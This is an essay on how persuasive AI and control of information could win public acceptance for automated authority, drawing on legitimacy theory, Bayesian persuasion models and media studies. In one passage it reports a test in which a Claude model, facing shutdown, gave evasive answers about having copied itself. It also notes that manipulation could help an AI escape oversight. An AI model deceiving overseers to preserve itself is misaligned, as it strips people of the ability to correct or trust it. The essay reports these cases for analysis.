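# AI persuasion, control of information and the acceptance of automated authority

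## What is the worry, and what do its terms mean?

Automated authority is power to make decisions that bind people, held by a computer system or exercised by officials through one. Much of it is already ordinary. Computer systems rank what people read, screen job applicants and sort benefit claims, and on this basis Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that AI systems "already govern". The evidence includes a 2020 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which examined the use of AI in 142 federal departments, agencies and sub-agencies. AI systems have also become able to converse and argue a case. A worry in AI governance is that persuasive AI, together with control over what people read and hear, could lead a public to regard rule by automated systems, or by the few people who own them, as rightful.

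An invented case shows how the parts might fit together. A government moves decisions on disability benefit from caseworkers to an AI system, which reads each file, sets the payment and writes the letter. A small office hears appeals. Most citizens learn about public affairs from two or three AI assistants, and anyone who asks one about the change reads that the new system is fair and was inevitable. The ministry could defend every sentence of that answer, but it leaves out that an appeal takes fourteen months. Two years later, most people tell pollsters that the system has a right to decide, and the ministry cites the polls when it moves housing decisions to AI as well.

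### The claim in five links

For a story like this to come true, five things have to hold:

1. AI can change what people believe.
2. Someone can steer what widely used AI systems tell people.
3. People can come to see decisions by automated systems as rightful.
4. Messages can bring that about.
5. The acceptance lasts, and it helps someone to concentrate power.

The worry as a whole is much less certain than any one of its five links. If each link had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance of all five holding would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about one third. The 80 per cent is only an illustration, as nobody has measured the real figure. Evidence for one link also does little to support the links next to it. A chatbot may change opinions on a tax bill without changing opinions on who should set taxes. And people might come to trust a benefit system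 because it pays on time, without any message having persuaded them.

Even if one link in the chain broke, a few people could still end up with most of the power. *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a tiny group controlling AI systems across the economy, government and the military, with no effective oversight. That scenario doesn't require public approval, but approval might make the group's power last longer. The sociologist Max Weber thought that faith in a social order makes behaviour more regular and stable than self-interest or habit can, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010). *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of persuasion by AI, gives the divine right of kings as an example of an idea that cemented the power of the people who spread it.

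### Authority and legitimacy

An authority expects people to treat its decisions as binding. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, explains that such a decision is meant to be a reason to act and to replace people's own weighing of the reasons. A teacher who sets homework, for example, expects her pupils to do it because she set it, rather than decide for themselves whether it is worth an evening. An authority is effective if enough people go along with it, whether or not it has a right to their obedience.

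Legitimacy is an authority's actual right to rule, whatever people believe about it. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that the authority has the right to decide and that they ought to obey it. Suppose a man in a yellow jacket stands at the entrance to a fair's car park and collects five pounds from each driver. The drivers pay because they think he works for the organisers. If he doesn't, he has perceived legitimacy but no legitimacy. An attendant the organisers did hire would have legitimacy even if every driver took him for a swindler, but he would lack perceived legitimacy.

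Philosophers disagree about what confers the right, and many social scientists study only the belief. Weber used "legitimacy" for the belief, and so does Abiri, following the political theorist David Beetham. "The system has become legitimate" can therefore be a report of changed opinion or a moral judgement, and an argument that switches between these meanings will seem to prove more than it does. In the benefit case, the polls establish perceived legitimacy, but the ministry cites them as if they also established that the system has the right.

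Abiri also distinguishes the belief that a system performs well from the belief that it has the right to decide. The main example is social media, where platforms gave far more people the means to publish and organise, but people still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules of speech. Similarly, if the benefit system made half as many errors as the caseworkers did, a claimant could accept this and still ask who authorised it.

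Beetham distinguishes people's beliefs about a particular authority from their beliefs about what would justify any authority. Messages could change either. An assistant might convince claimants that the new system meets their standard of a fair hearing, or it might gradually lower that standard, so that they no longer think a fair hearing needs a person who listens. A survey with questions only about the system would miss the second change.

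### Persuasion, manipulation and propaganda

Persuasion, in the broad sense, means changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication. If a friend convinces you to take the earlier train by showing you the timetable, they have persuaded you with a reason you can check. Philosophers call this rational persuasion.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence on a person's decisions that works by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. In their example, someone who wants a partner to clean the house falsely says that the partner's mother is coming to visit. The partner reasons well, but from a false belief. Coercion, by contrast, removes options, and its target usually knows what is happening. They treat lying as one method of manipulation among several, since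 a manipulator can also play on guilt or desire, or slant true facts. They consider nutrition labels harmless but find it plausible that a cafeteria manipulates its customers when it puts the salad at eye level, though they add that some benefit might justify that placement.

A definition of manipulation that requires concealment seems too narrow. Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out, and most people would still call them manipulative. Some philosophers define manipulation as trickery, some as pressure that stops short of coercion, and some as either. A workable definition, a little looser than Susser's, is that manipulation is influence that bypasses people's judgement by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses. This definition also doesn't require intent. The *International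 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, discusses manipulative effects that no developer meant to produce, and a definition that required intent would assume without argument that these effects are not manipulation.

Does the assistants' answer about the benefit system count? It leaves out the fourteen-month wait, which is the kind of fact that would change many readers' minds, and it depends on their not thinking to ask. A ministry spokesman might reply that every description puts some facts first and leaves others out. Defenders of cafeteria layouts make the same point, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers it with the example of a crowded subway car. Jones cannot avoid bumping into other passengers, but this does not entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. Similarly, the fact that every answer omits something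 does not excuse this omission if someone chose it to keep claimants quiet.

Scholars also disagree about how much manipulation harms its target. Susser and colleagues argue that the deeper harm is the loss of autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply in the same journal, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy must show it empirically.

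Propaganda is organised communication meant to shape a public's beliefs for a political end, and it need not contain any falsehoods. *Slopaganda* (Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard, 2025) gives the example of a news outlet that reports offences by white citizens as "crime" and offences by immigrants as "immigrant crime". Each report may be accurate, but the labels still direct readers' attention where the outlet wants it. Klincewicz and colleagues also observe that propaganda serves people who do not believe it. Officials who must authorise a policy may need only something plausible to cite. A ministry whose staff privately doubt the benefit system could use the assistants' answer this way.

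They also argue that generative AI changes the form of propaganda. Every reader of a newspaper sees the same text, so critics can read it and respond. An AI assistant can word its answer differently for each person, which leaves critics no common text to respond to.

### How a language model is made and instructed

The assistants in the invented case run on large language models, AI systems that learn from text and can then write and converse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build such a system in stages. They first collect a huge amount of text, largely from the internet, and filter it. In pre-training, the model typically practises predicting what comes next in this text, and each error leads to small adjustments in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal parts affect one another. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds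 of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has learned a lot about the world but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of the answers they want. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers to reward some kinds of output and penalise others. Much of an assistant's manner comes from this stage, including what it declines to discuss and how it handles disputed questions. Developers then combine the model with other software, such as filters and web search, and keep updating the product after release.

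The product's operator can also put standing instructions, called the system prompt, at the start of every conversation. The system prompt is written in ordinary language ("keep answers short", "do not discuss competitors"), does not change the model's weights, and is not normally shown to users. Companies often build services on another company's model, so the firm that wrote the system prompt may not be the one that did the post-training.

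*Artificial Influence* stresses that developers can alter a model's weights as they please but do not program them explicitly, and that nobody quite knows how to instil a property such as honesty. A favourable answer about the benefit system could therefore have several origins, and a citizen reading it cannot tell which applies. Ministry press releases may have outnumbered critical articles in the training text, or the people who rated answers may have liked reassuring ones. The web search may have returned the ministry's own page first, or the system prompt may contain a sentence about the benefit system.

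### Three possible authors

The most familiar worry is that a government or a company will use AI to win acceptance for itself. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI systems extend the reach of authoritarian practices, lower their cost and obscure who is accountable, but do not originate them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes two ways this influence could become concentrated. Powerful actors already spend heavily on swaying the public, and better persuaders would give them more influence for the same money. If every side in a contest had the best systems, the advantage would pass to the firms that build and control them. The paper also allows for the opposite result, because AI seems to persuade largely by supplying a lot of information, which could leave citizens better informed. An assistant that mentioned the fourteen-month wait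 without being asked would have made the benefit system harder to defend.

The author might also be an AI system pursuing goals that neither its developers nor its users chose. Manipulation could help such a system escape oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces an exchange from a test in which researchers told a version of Anthropic's model Claude to defend its goal at all costs, then showed it messages suggesting that they would shut it down and replace it. The model gave evasive answers about having copied itself. The test is evidence that a model can deceive in the service of a goal, but it is much weaker evidence about whether models acquire such goals unprompted, because the researchers supplied the goal and the urgency.

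AI might also persuade people without anyone being responsible for it. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. *Artificial Influence* notes that Google had not meant the model to convince him of anything, and partly for this reason the paper defines AI persuasion without reference to intent. On a larger scale, commercial incentives might favour systems that leave people with whatever beliefs make them more predictable or more profitable customers. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists the homogenisation of beliefs among seven threats to democratic governance. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, said in a podcast interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025 that a gradual erosion of people's ability to understand the world could be as dangerous as a deliberate grab for power.

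A drift of this kind needs a different version of the claim's steering link, because nobody has to steer the assistants if enough of them lean the same way at once. A drift would also be harder to prove, since it shows only in the answers, whereas a minister who orders a company to change its system prompt leaves a record and can be held to account for it. Drift and intent can also combine. A minister who notices that the assistants happen to flatter her department can keep that advantage by leaving them alone.

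### Acceptance, fear, resignation and dependence

Suppose four claimants receive the same reduced payment and none of them appeals, so the ministry counts four settled cases in its statistics. The first thinks that the system had the right to decide and that she ought to abide by the result. The second believes neither, but fears that a complaint will go on his file. The third thinks the decision is wrong but an appeal would be hopeless. The fourth has no view about rights, but she can't pay the rent without the money and will go along with any procedure that delivers it.

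Only the first woman accepts the system's authority. The others comply out of fear, resignation or dependence, and changed circumstances would reveal the differences. The frightened man might appeal if he could do it anonymously. The resigned claimant would appeal if it were quick and cheap, and the dependent one would leave if another source of income became available. The first woman would probably still comply in every case. This is roughly why Weber treated belief as a separate support of power, and it affects whether acceptance would last. A government that relies on fear has to keep watching and punishing people, and one that relies on resignation has to make sure no alternative looks realistic.

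The assistants call the system both "fair" and "inevitable", but only "fair" gives people a reason to accept it. Calling it inevitable mainly implies that resistance is pointless. A campaign that convinced people only that the system was inevitable would keep them quiet without making them see it as legitimate.

Dependence is the hardest of the three to distinguish from acceptance because it can lead to acceptance. Someone who relies on an assistant to explain every official letter may slip into deference, adopting the assistant's judgement in place of their own. They may then sincerely believe that the system has the right to decide because the assistant presents this as settled. Surveys seldom detect these differences. A question about whether people are comfortable with the benefit system, or would comply with it, could count all four claimants as supporters. Asking whether the system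 has the right to decide is a better test of acceptance, although the man who worries about his file has a reason to say yes to that too.

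## When does acceptance make an authority legitimate?

A perfect survey could measure an automated system's perceived legitimacy by identifying everyone who sincerely believes it has the right to decide. Theorists disagree about whether that belief shows that the system has the right. Some think it does, others think it depends on why people hold the belief, and on one influential account the belief hardly matters.

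A hypothetical case helps to compare these views. A tax office has an AI system read every return, set the bill and impose penalties. Independent auditors find that the system gets 1% of bills wrong, while people who work out their own tax get about 10% wrong. For the self-employed, who are a tenth of taxpayers, the system gets 6% of bills wrong, but they would get only 3% wrong with an accountant's help. The government campaigns for the system, and most of the public comes to accept it.

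### Belief, and what would justify it

Weber wanted to explain why people obey. Rulers claim a right to obedience based on tradition, personal charisma or legality. To predict behaviour, a sociologist needs to know whether people believe the claim, regardless of whether it is true. Modern states mostly base the claim on legality. People pay the tax inspector because she holds an office under rules they consider proper. Because the AI system's bills arrive on the same letterhead, people might extend this belief to it without any campaign to persuade them.

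This is a sensible way to predict whether people will pay. But as an account of the right to rule, it has the awkward implication that a government that lies convincingly has as much right to rule as one that tells the truth.

Beetham objected to Weber on roughly these lines in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991). Abiri cites Beetham for the definition of legitimacy as a widespread belief, but Beetham argues in the book against equating legitimacy with such a belief. For him, power is legitimate if it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which is different from their believing it is legitimate. Similarly, a vegetarian may believe a soup suits her diet because the waiter told her so, but if it contains chicken stock, she is mistaken, because it doesn't meet her own standard.

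Beetham set three conditions:

1. Those in power gained it and use it according to established rules.
2. Beliefs that rulers and subjects share can justify those rules.
3. Subjects express consent through their actions, for example by voting or taking an oath.

The tax office meets the first condition if parliament passed a law that allows automated assessment. The second condition is harder to meet. If nearly everyone in the country thinks that tax errors should not fall mainly on one group, the figures for the self-employed count against the system, even if nobody has noticed them. Paying a bill under threat of a penalty would be poor evidence of consent.

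Beetham's account therefore allows that a public can be wrong about its own government. It offers less protection against a campaign that lowers the public's standards, because lower standards make the second condition easier to meet.

### Can accuracy give a right to decide?

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's, rather than starting from people's beliefs about authority. His answer, the normal justification thesis, is that an authority is justified if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by following their own judgement. Suppose a hiker caught in fog wants to get down the mountain alive. If she is more likely to do so by obeying her guide than by choosing her own path, the guide's instructions have authority over her, even if she resents them.

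Raz adds two conditions. First, getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself. A computer that could pick better spouses than people do would not gain the right to arrange marriages. Second, people must be able to form reliable beliefs that the authority is legitimate, as Placani explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Placani criticises this condition, but it will matter for the government's campaign because a campaign can affect what people are able to find out.

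An accurate AI could do well by this standard. Most people have reason to pay their fair share of tax, few would mind not having calculated it themselves, and they can learn from the auditors' report how reliable the system is. An employee with a simple return who would make ten errors in 100 does better by following an AI that makes one. But Raz makes the comparison separately for each person, and a shopkeeper with a good accountant does worse by following the system. Its average accuracy gives her no reason to follow it, though she may still have some reason to, because taxation needs a common procedure and would break down if everyone paid the sum they thought correct.

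Many critics think accuracy is the wrong kind of reason for treating an authority as legitimate. Your neighbour can't send you a binding tax bill, however good an accountant she is. Raz discusses the common criticism that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled, and considers whether consent or membership of a community could create one. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on authority describes a democratic view in which an assembly has authority, within limits, because it treats every citizen as an equal in making the law, regardless of how good the resulting laws are.

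A defender of Raz can reply that paying the neighbour would not help you do what you have reason to do, since the money would not reach the treasury and nobody else would follow her bills. But this reply does not work for a company that has already taken over tax collection and runs it well. People would have good reason to pay the company, and it would still seem to lack the right to collect. The objection from standing therefore seems right, but it does not rule out an AI tax office, because an elected parliament can give the office its standing by law and cite the system's accuracy as its reason. This justification becomes less convincing as the system's powers grow. If the system also set tax rates, parliament would be handing over the decisions in which citizens are supposed to count as equals.

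Another objection is that citizens cannot take part in decisions they cannot follow. The legal philosopher John Danaher made this case in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), using "algocracy" to mean government that relies on algorithms. He modelled it on David Estlund's argument against rule by experts. Estlund accepts that experts may know best but denies that this entitles them to rule people who could reasonably reject their authority. Danaher worried that algorithms may produce better decisions through reasoning that few people, or none, can understand, leaving little room for human participation. He doubted that either resisting or accommodating such systems would succeed without sacrificing other things people value in public decisions.

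Few people understand the tax code now, and most could not check a human inspector's work. But they can ask the inspector for her reasons or hire an accountant who understands them. An automated system that learned its own patterns from millions of tax returns might make decisions that even the accountant could not understand.

The philosopher Seth Lazar draws a duty of explanation from this. As Abiri reports, Lazar calls automated systems "automatic authorities" when they substantially determine what people may know and have, and what their options will be. Those who design and deploy such systems owe the public enough explanation for a reasonable person to judge whether the power over them is legitimate. This duty requires more than evidence of reliability. Accuracy is enough to justify trusting a thermometer, but not to justify a system's power to fine people.

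Abiri thinks that published principles, short letters giving reasons in plain language and a way to contest the result could be enough, without every output being open to detailed examination. That seems achievable for an ordinary tax bill, because the tax rules are public and a letter can name the deduction that the system refused. It is harder when the decision is to investigate someone for fraud, because the system may have flagged their return for a combination of hundreds of details that matches no rule.

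### Acceptance that power produces

Neither accuracy nor explanation settles whether the public's acceptance makes an authority legitimate. *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), by the philosopher Bernard Williams, argues that a state must justify its power to every person over whom it claims authority, and that successful domination is not a justification. Acceptance by its subjects seems to be better evidence, but Williams noticed that rulers can drill people into accepting their rule. He therefore proposed the critical theory principle, which says that acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power it is supposed to justify produced the acceptance.

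Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, interprets this as a ban on a kind of circular reasoning. If people accept a state only because its own media and schools trained them to, they are relying on the state's own assurance that it is reliable. Similarly, someone who suspects his bank of fraud would be reasoning in a circle if he trusted the bank's helpline to tell him otherwise.

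An AI that persuades people to accept AI rule can create the same circle. For example, a citizen might ask her assistant whether an AI should assess taxes and get a persuasive case for it, when everything else she knows about the subject also came from the assistant. If the government controls the assistant, Williams's principle applies quite directly, since the power that taxes her also produced her belief in its right to do so. If a private company runs the assistant independently, the principle as Williams worded it does not apply, because the company that persuaded her is separate from the tax office that can coerce her.

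Aytac also worries about the principle's scope. People might side with their rulers because they share a social identity with them, and the way the rulers treat some third group may be part of that identity. The rulers' power then helps to produce the acceptance without coercing those who accept them. Aytac calls this a cognitive bias rather than domination, and thinks that a theory of state legitimacy should rule out only domination. A principle this narrow would probably not cover an unintended drift of opinion in which many assistants happen to favour automated government. That may be right for deciding whether a state has wronged its subjects. But people's acceptance of a system is weak evidence that it has the right to rule if the system's own power helped to produce that acceptance, whether or not anyone intended this.

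All education and public argument also shape belief. Government-funded compulsory schools, for example, teach children that their constitution is fair. If any influence by the state disqualified people's acceptance of it, no state could earn acceptance that counts. Williams called the principle sound but said the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as "produced by" coercive power.

In an earlier book, *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams imagined people who reflect on how they came to believe that their social order is just, and asked whether they would give up the belief once they understood its origin. Rulers have a motive to teach that their rule is just whether or not it is. Children are also compelled to learn geography, but their teachers have no obvious motive to teach it falsely, and the lessons give pupils ways to check what they are taught. Newey's *Real legitimation, anarchism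 and power loop* presents Williams's test as a hypothetical question about whether the ruled would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force.

This is an improvement, because it lets people keep beliefs they first got from someone powerful. A citizen who learns that the ministry wrote her assistant's answer might check the auditors' report and conclude that the answer was right. But the result depends on what else people believe when they reconsider. If they keep everything the assistant taught them, almost any belief will survive. The outcome will depend on the critic's opinions if a critic replaces their other beliefs with better ones. The closest practical test may be to give people balanced information and time to argue, and then see what they think.

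### DeliberationBench

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses this idea to measure AI influence. Its standard is the deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. People who disagree about which way opinions should move can still agree that this is a fair way to change them.

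The benchmark uses 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals cover voting, climate and energy, taxes, benefits and chatbot design. The researchers recruited 4,088 people in the United States, asked for their views on one group of proposals and assigned each person to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed the proposals with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The only instruction in the system prompt for the policy discussions was to keep the model's name and maker secret, so the study measured how much the models influenced people by default, not how much they could when instructed to persuade.

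The participants gave their views again after conversations that lasted ten minutes on average. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same way as it had in the deliberative polls. If there were no real connection, an association at least this strong would appear about 2 per cent of the time for the general political questions and 1 per cent for the questions about chatbots. The group that talked about travel showed no such association, which suggests that discussing the issues produced it.

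Hewitt and colleagues see this as provisional evidence that the models' influence is broadly desirable. They also found that the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the deliberative polls, but was essentially unchanged after the conversations with AI. The spread of opinion fell in the polls and rose slightly after the AI conversations, although the rise was not clearly larger than in the travel group. The researchers suggest that models may be more likely than fellow citizens to tell people what they want to hear, but they did not test this.

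A chatbot can shift opinion in the same direction as deliberation without influencing people fairly. If deliberation raises support for nuclear power because people learn how modern reactors work, a chatbot could produce the same shift with invented safety statistics. Hewitt and colleagues accept that models may work through quite different mechanisms, and they advise against training models to score well on the benchmark. A model might also fairly move opinion in a different direction, by supplying a good argument that the citizens' assembly missed.

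An overall association can also hide the case that matters most, because a model could match the deliberative polls on 64 proposals and depart from them on the one that affects its maker's power. Hewitt and colleagues say that divergences that benefit the model's maker would be especially concerning. None of their 65 proposals concerns whether an AI system should make binding decisions about people, so the result provides little evidence about how models influence acceptance of automated authority.

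### One tax office, three campaigns

Suppose the government defends its tax office by publishing the auditors' whole report, including the figures for the self-employed. Newspapers and opposition parties argue about it, and most people come to accept the system. The government paid for the campaign, so its power helped to cause the acceptance, but people who learned this would have little reason to change their minds. They could check the evidence, so the acceptance passes Williams's test. By Raz's standard, the system has a good claim to authority over employees and a weaker one over the shopkeeper, who at least knows the figures for self-employed people like her. Even after a truthful campaign, Beetham would still require a valid law and rules that fit the country's shared beliefs, and Lazar would require an explanation of the system's decisions.

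Now suppose the government's leaflet gives only the overall figure, one error in 100. Every sentence in it is true, and the system is as accurate as before, so the normal justification thesis gives the same results. But people can no longer tell what those results are. The shopkeeper can't tell that the system serves her badly. The employee correctly believes that it serves him well, but he would have read the same leaflet if the system had served him badly. If they learned of the omission, she might withdraw her support and he might not, so Williams's test could give different results for different groups. DeliberationBench might not detect the problem. If reading the whole report would also make citizens more favourable, the leaflet's effect would be in the approved direction, even if it moved opinion three times as far as the report would.

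In the last version, the government announces that the system has never made a mistake, and hides the auditors' report. For Weber, the office is just as legitimate as before if people believe the announcement. For Williams, their acceptance doesn't count, because it rests on a lie that the government used its power to protect, and most people would feel cheated if they found out. The result is more mixed on Raz's account. The government has made it much harder for people to know whether they should defer to the system, so the knowability condition probably fails. But the system still gets only one bill in 100 wrong, so an employee who discovered the lie would probably still have a good reason to pay his tax bill, even though he would have every reason to distrust the government.

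## How has control of information won acceptance for rulers?

Lying to the public, as the tax office did in its last campaign, works only while people believe the government. But many rulers have gained from controlling official news even when people knew it was slanted. A ruler can choose which facts come out, convince people that he governs well, or show them that resistance would be hopeless. The last can keep people quiet without convincing anyone that he has a right to rule.

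### Persuading people who expect a slant

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a biased source can persuade a perfectly rational audience that knows about the bias. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants convictions, while a judge wants to convict only the guilty. The prosecutor must by law report everything he finds, but he decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. If he chooses well, the judge convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty.

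The same numbers can describe a hypothetical automated administration. Suppose ministries set up 100 automated benefit systems, of which 30 work and 70 don't. Citizens know these proportions but can't tell which systems work, and they will accept a system if they think it is at least 50% likely to work. If the ministries report nothing, citizens give each system a 30% chance of working and reject them all. If the ministries report truthfully which systems work, citizens accept those 30.

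The ministries do better with a lenient test. Every working system passes it, and so do three sevenths of the failing ones, which is 30 out of 70. Half of the 60 systems that pass therefore work. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that a system works, given that it passed, is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

That is just enough, so citizens accept 60 systems instead of 30, even though they know the ministries designed the test to produce passes. A bad result leaves a ministry no worse off, because citizens would have rejected the system anyway.

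The citizens gain nothing from these reports, because they wrongly accept 30 failing systems, and if they had ignored the ministries they would have wrongly rejected 30 working ones.

In this example, the ministries can get at most 60% of the systems accepted, which is the public's starting estimate (0.3) divided by the confidence it demands (0.5). If citizens demanded 75% confidence, the ministries could win acceptance for only 40 systems. A campaign that lowered the public's standard from 75% to 50% would therefore add 20 acceptances without improving any system.

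Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating would serve the sender better with an audience like this, so a more eloquent ministry would still win acceptance for only 60 of the 100 systems. But if citizens took every report at face value, the ministry could report success every time and they would accept all 100.

The example assumes that citizens share the same starting estimate and the same standard, reason without mistakes, know how the test works and have no other source of information. It also assumes that a ministry can't hide or change a result it dislikes. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this last assumption for settings such as medical research, where scientists must register a trial before it starts. Governments often have more freedom to hide or change results.

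*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines what happens when the audience can't tell whether a leader dictated a report. Suppose an independent office tests the benefit systems, but a ministry sometimes overrules it and announces a pass. If the ministry does this less than three sevenths of the time, the office can compensate with a stricter test, and citizens still accept 60 systems. If the ministry does it more often, a pass is too likely to be false, however strict the test, and citizens accept none. A government can therefore gain from a statistics office that it doesn't fully control.

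### Adding an audit

Checking the ministries' claims may not help if the check is weak. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, Min and Ederer (2025) added to the model a chance that a lie is exposed. They found that when this chance is small, the sender lies more and cancels out the effect of the check.

Suppose each ministry now simply announces success or failure, following a policy that citizens know. An independent audit exposes a share *d* of the false claims of success, and it never wrongly accuses a ministry that told the truth. Assume also that ministries always announce success when their system works. Out of 100 systems, the results are as follows:

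| Share of false claims exposed (*d*) | False claims of success | False claims exposed | Systems accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| 25% | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| 57% (4/7) | 70 | 40 | 60 |
| 80% | 70 | 56 | 44 |
| 100% | 70 | 70 | 30 |

A claim that survives the audit is more credible than one that nobody checked, and the ministries use up this extra credibility by making more false claims. As long as 30 false claims survive, citizens accept 60 systems. When *d* reaches four sevenths, the ministries are claiming success for every failing system, so they cannot add more false claims. Beyond that point, the share of systems accepted falls to 0.3 + 0.7(1 − *d*).

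In Min and Ederer's full model, a sender facing a strong audit does slightly better by sometimes reporting failure when the system works. If the audit exposes the false report, citizens learn that the system is good. If it doesn't, a report of failure is ambiguous enough for citizens to accept the system anyway. At *d* = 80%, this strategy would raise acceptance from 44 systems to about 47.

Governments still have reason to worry about weak auditors. Min and Ederer assume that the sender cares about being caught only because it affects that one decision. But if auditors caught a minister in 30 false claims, she might lose her job, and citizens might stop believing her about everything else. The result applies best to governments that can survive exposure.

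Real citizens also rarely face a question with only two possible answers. *Bayesian Persuasion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong that shares its title with Kamenica and Gentzkow's paper, raises the problem that listing every possible state of the world may usually be impossible in practice. A benefit system may be fast, cheap to run, cruel to a few people and hard to appeal against, and a government can influence which of these features people think about at all.

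### Seeming competent

Many twentieth-century dictators ruled by terror. Guriev and Treisman (2019) argue in *Informational Autocrats* that a newer kind of autocrat stays in power mainly by convincing the public that he is competent. He uses propaganda, and he censors or buys off the well-informed people who could contradict it.

Guriev and Treisman (2020) formalised this in *A theory of informational autocracy*. Citizens can't directly observe whether their leader is competent, so they judge from their living standards, state propaganda and what an informed elite tells them through independent media. If they decide he is incompetent, they overthrow him. He can pay for propaganda, censorship, police or favours for the elite, but this leaves less for the public to consume. An incompetent ruler who spends too much on his reputation therefore damages it, because people notice they are getting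 poorer.

Guriev and Treisman support the theory with data showing that recent autocracies use less violence, try harder to conceal repression, imitate democracy more and rely less on official ideology. Leaders talked more about their performance and less about what happens to their enemies, and the elite and the wider public saw the regime differently. These trends fit the theory but don't establish it, because a ruler might also hide his violence for other reasons, such as avoiding foreign sanctions. The new autocrats still use force. Some use a great deal of it against ethnic insurgencies, and they punish journalists while disguising the reason.

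This kind of support depends on performance, which Abiri distinguishes from the right to decide. Someone who backs a president because the economy is growing may stop backing him when it shrinks. Elections and other imitations of democracy may be an attempt to make people also believe that the president is entitled to his office.

### Russian television and German radio

If rulers depend on what people hear, adding or removing a channel should change how people vote. Russia's 1999 parliamentary election provided a test. NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three quarters of the population could receive it. In *Media and Political Persuasion*, Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011) compared places that received NTV with similar places that didn't. They argued that reception was close to random after accounting for differences such as town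 size.

Access to NTV is estimated to have cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points. In a separate survey, people who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition than non-viewers who had reported the same voting intentions a month earlier.

These are large effects for a single channel. But NTV was independent of the government, not neutral, because its owner favoured one of the opposition parties. The study therefore measured how voters responded to hearing a rival's case as well as the government's, and it can't show how they would have reacted to impartial news. An autocrat has reason to fear both a rival's case and impartial news. A state-controlled company took over NTV in 2001.

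In Germany, radio helped the Weimar government and then, within a few years, the Nazis. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov, Petrova and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with better and worse radio reception. While the Weimar government controlled political broadcasting and used it in its own favour, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could listen. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and his party gained control of the radio. By the election on 5 March, radio was increasing the Nazi vote. Broadcasts later helped the party to recruit members.

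Lasting differences between the areas, such as wealth, can't easily explain the reversal, because they would hardly have changed in five weeks. The reversal suggests that the content of the broadcasts mattered and that controlling the transmitters gave an advantage. But by then the Nazis were also using the police and street violence against their opponents, so radio can explain only part of their success in March.

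The same researchers studied the effects of antisemitic broadcasts. The whole country received the same programme, but it encouraged people to denounce and attack Jews in places where antisemitism had historically been strong, and reduced support for its message in places where antisemitism had been weak.

### When people don't look for the censored news

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested whether a ruler who blocks information needs a barrier that nobody can get around. The study involved about 1,800 university students in Beijing. Chen and Yang gave some of the students free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months.

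Access alone changed very little. Nearly half of the students who got the tool didn't use it, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Chen and Yang then encouraged some students to read foreign news, partly through quizzes that rewarded answers found there. These students kept reading after the rewards ended. They learned more about events the government censored, trusted the government less and became less optimistic about the economy.

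The students had apparently not known what they were missing. If they had stayed away mainly out of fear, a few quizzes would probably not have overcome it for so long. Students also passed on some of what they learned, but the effect was small. Chen and Yang calculated that China's censorship could therefore survive even if many people gained access to the open internet. Students at universities in Beijing are hardly typical of the Chinese population, although they might be expected to be more curious about foreign news than most people.

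Low demand makes information easier to control, since the government doesn't have to catch every determined reader if most people never try. But support that relies on low demand is fragile, because the experiment also showed that views can change a great deal once people start reading.

### Propaganda that persuades nobody

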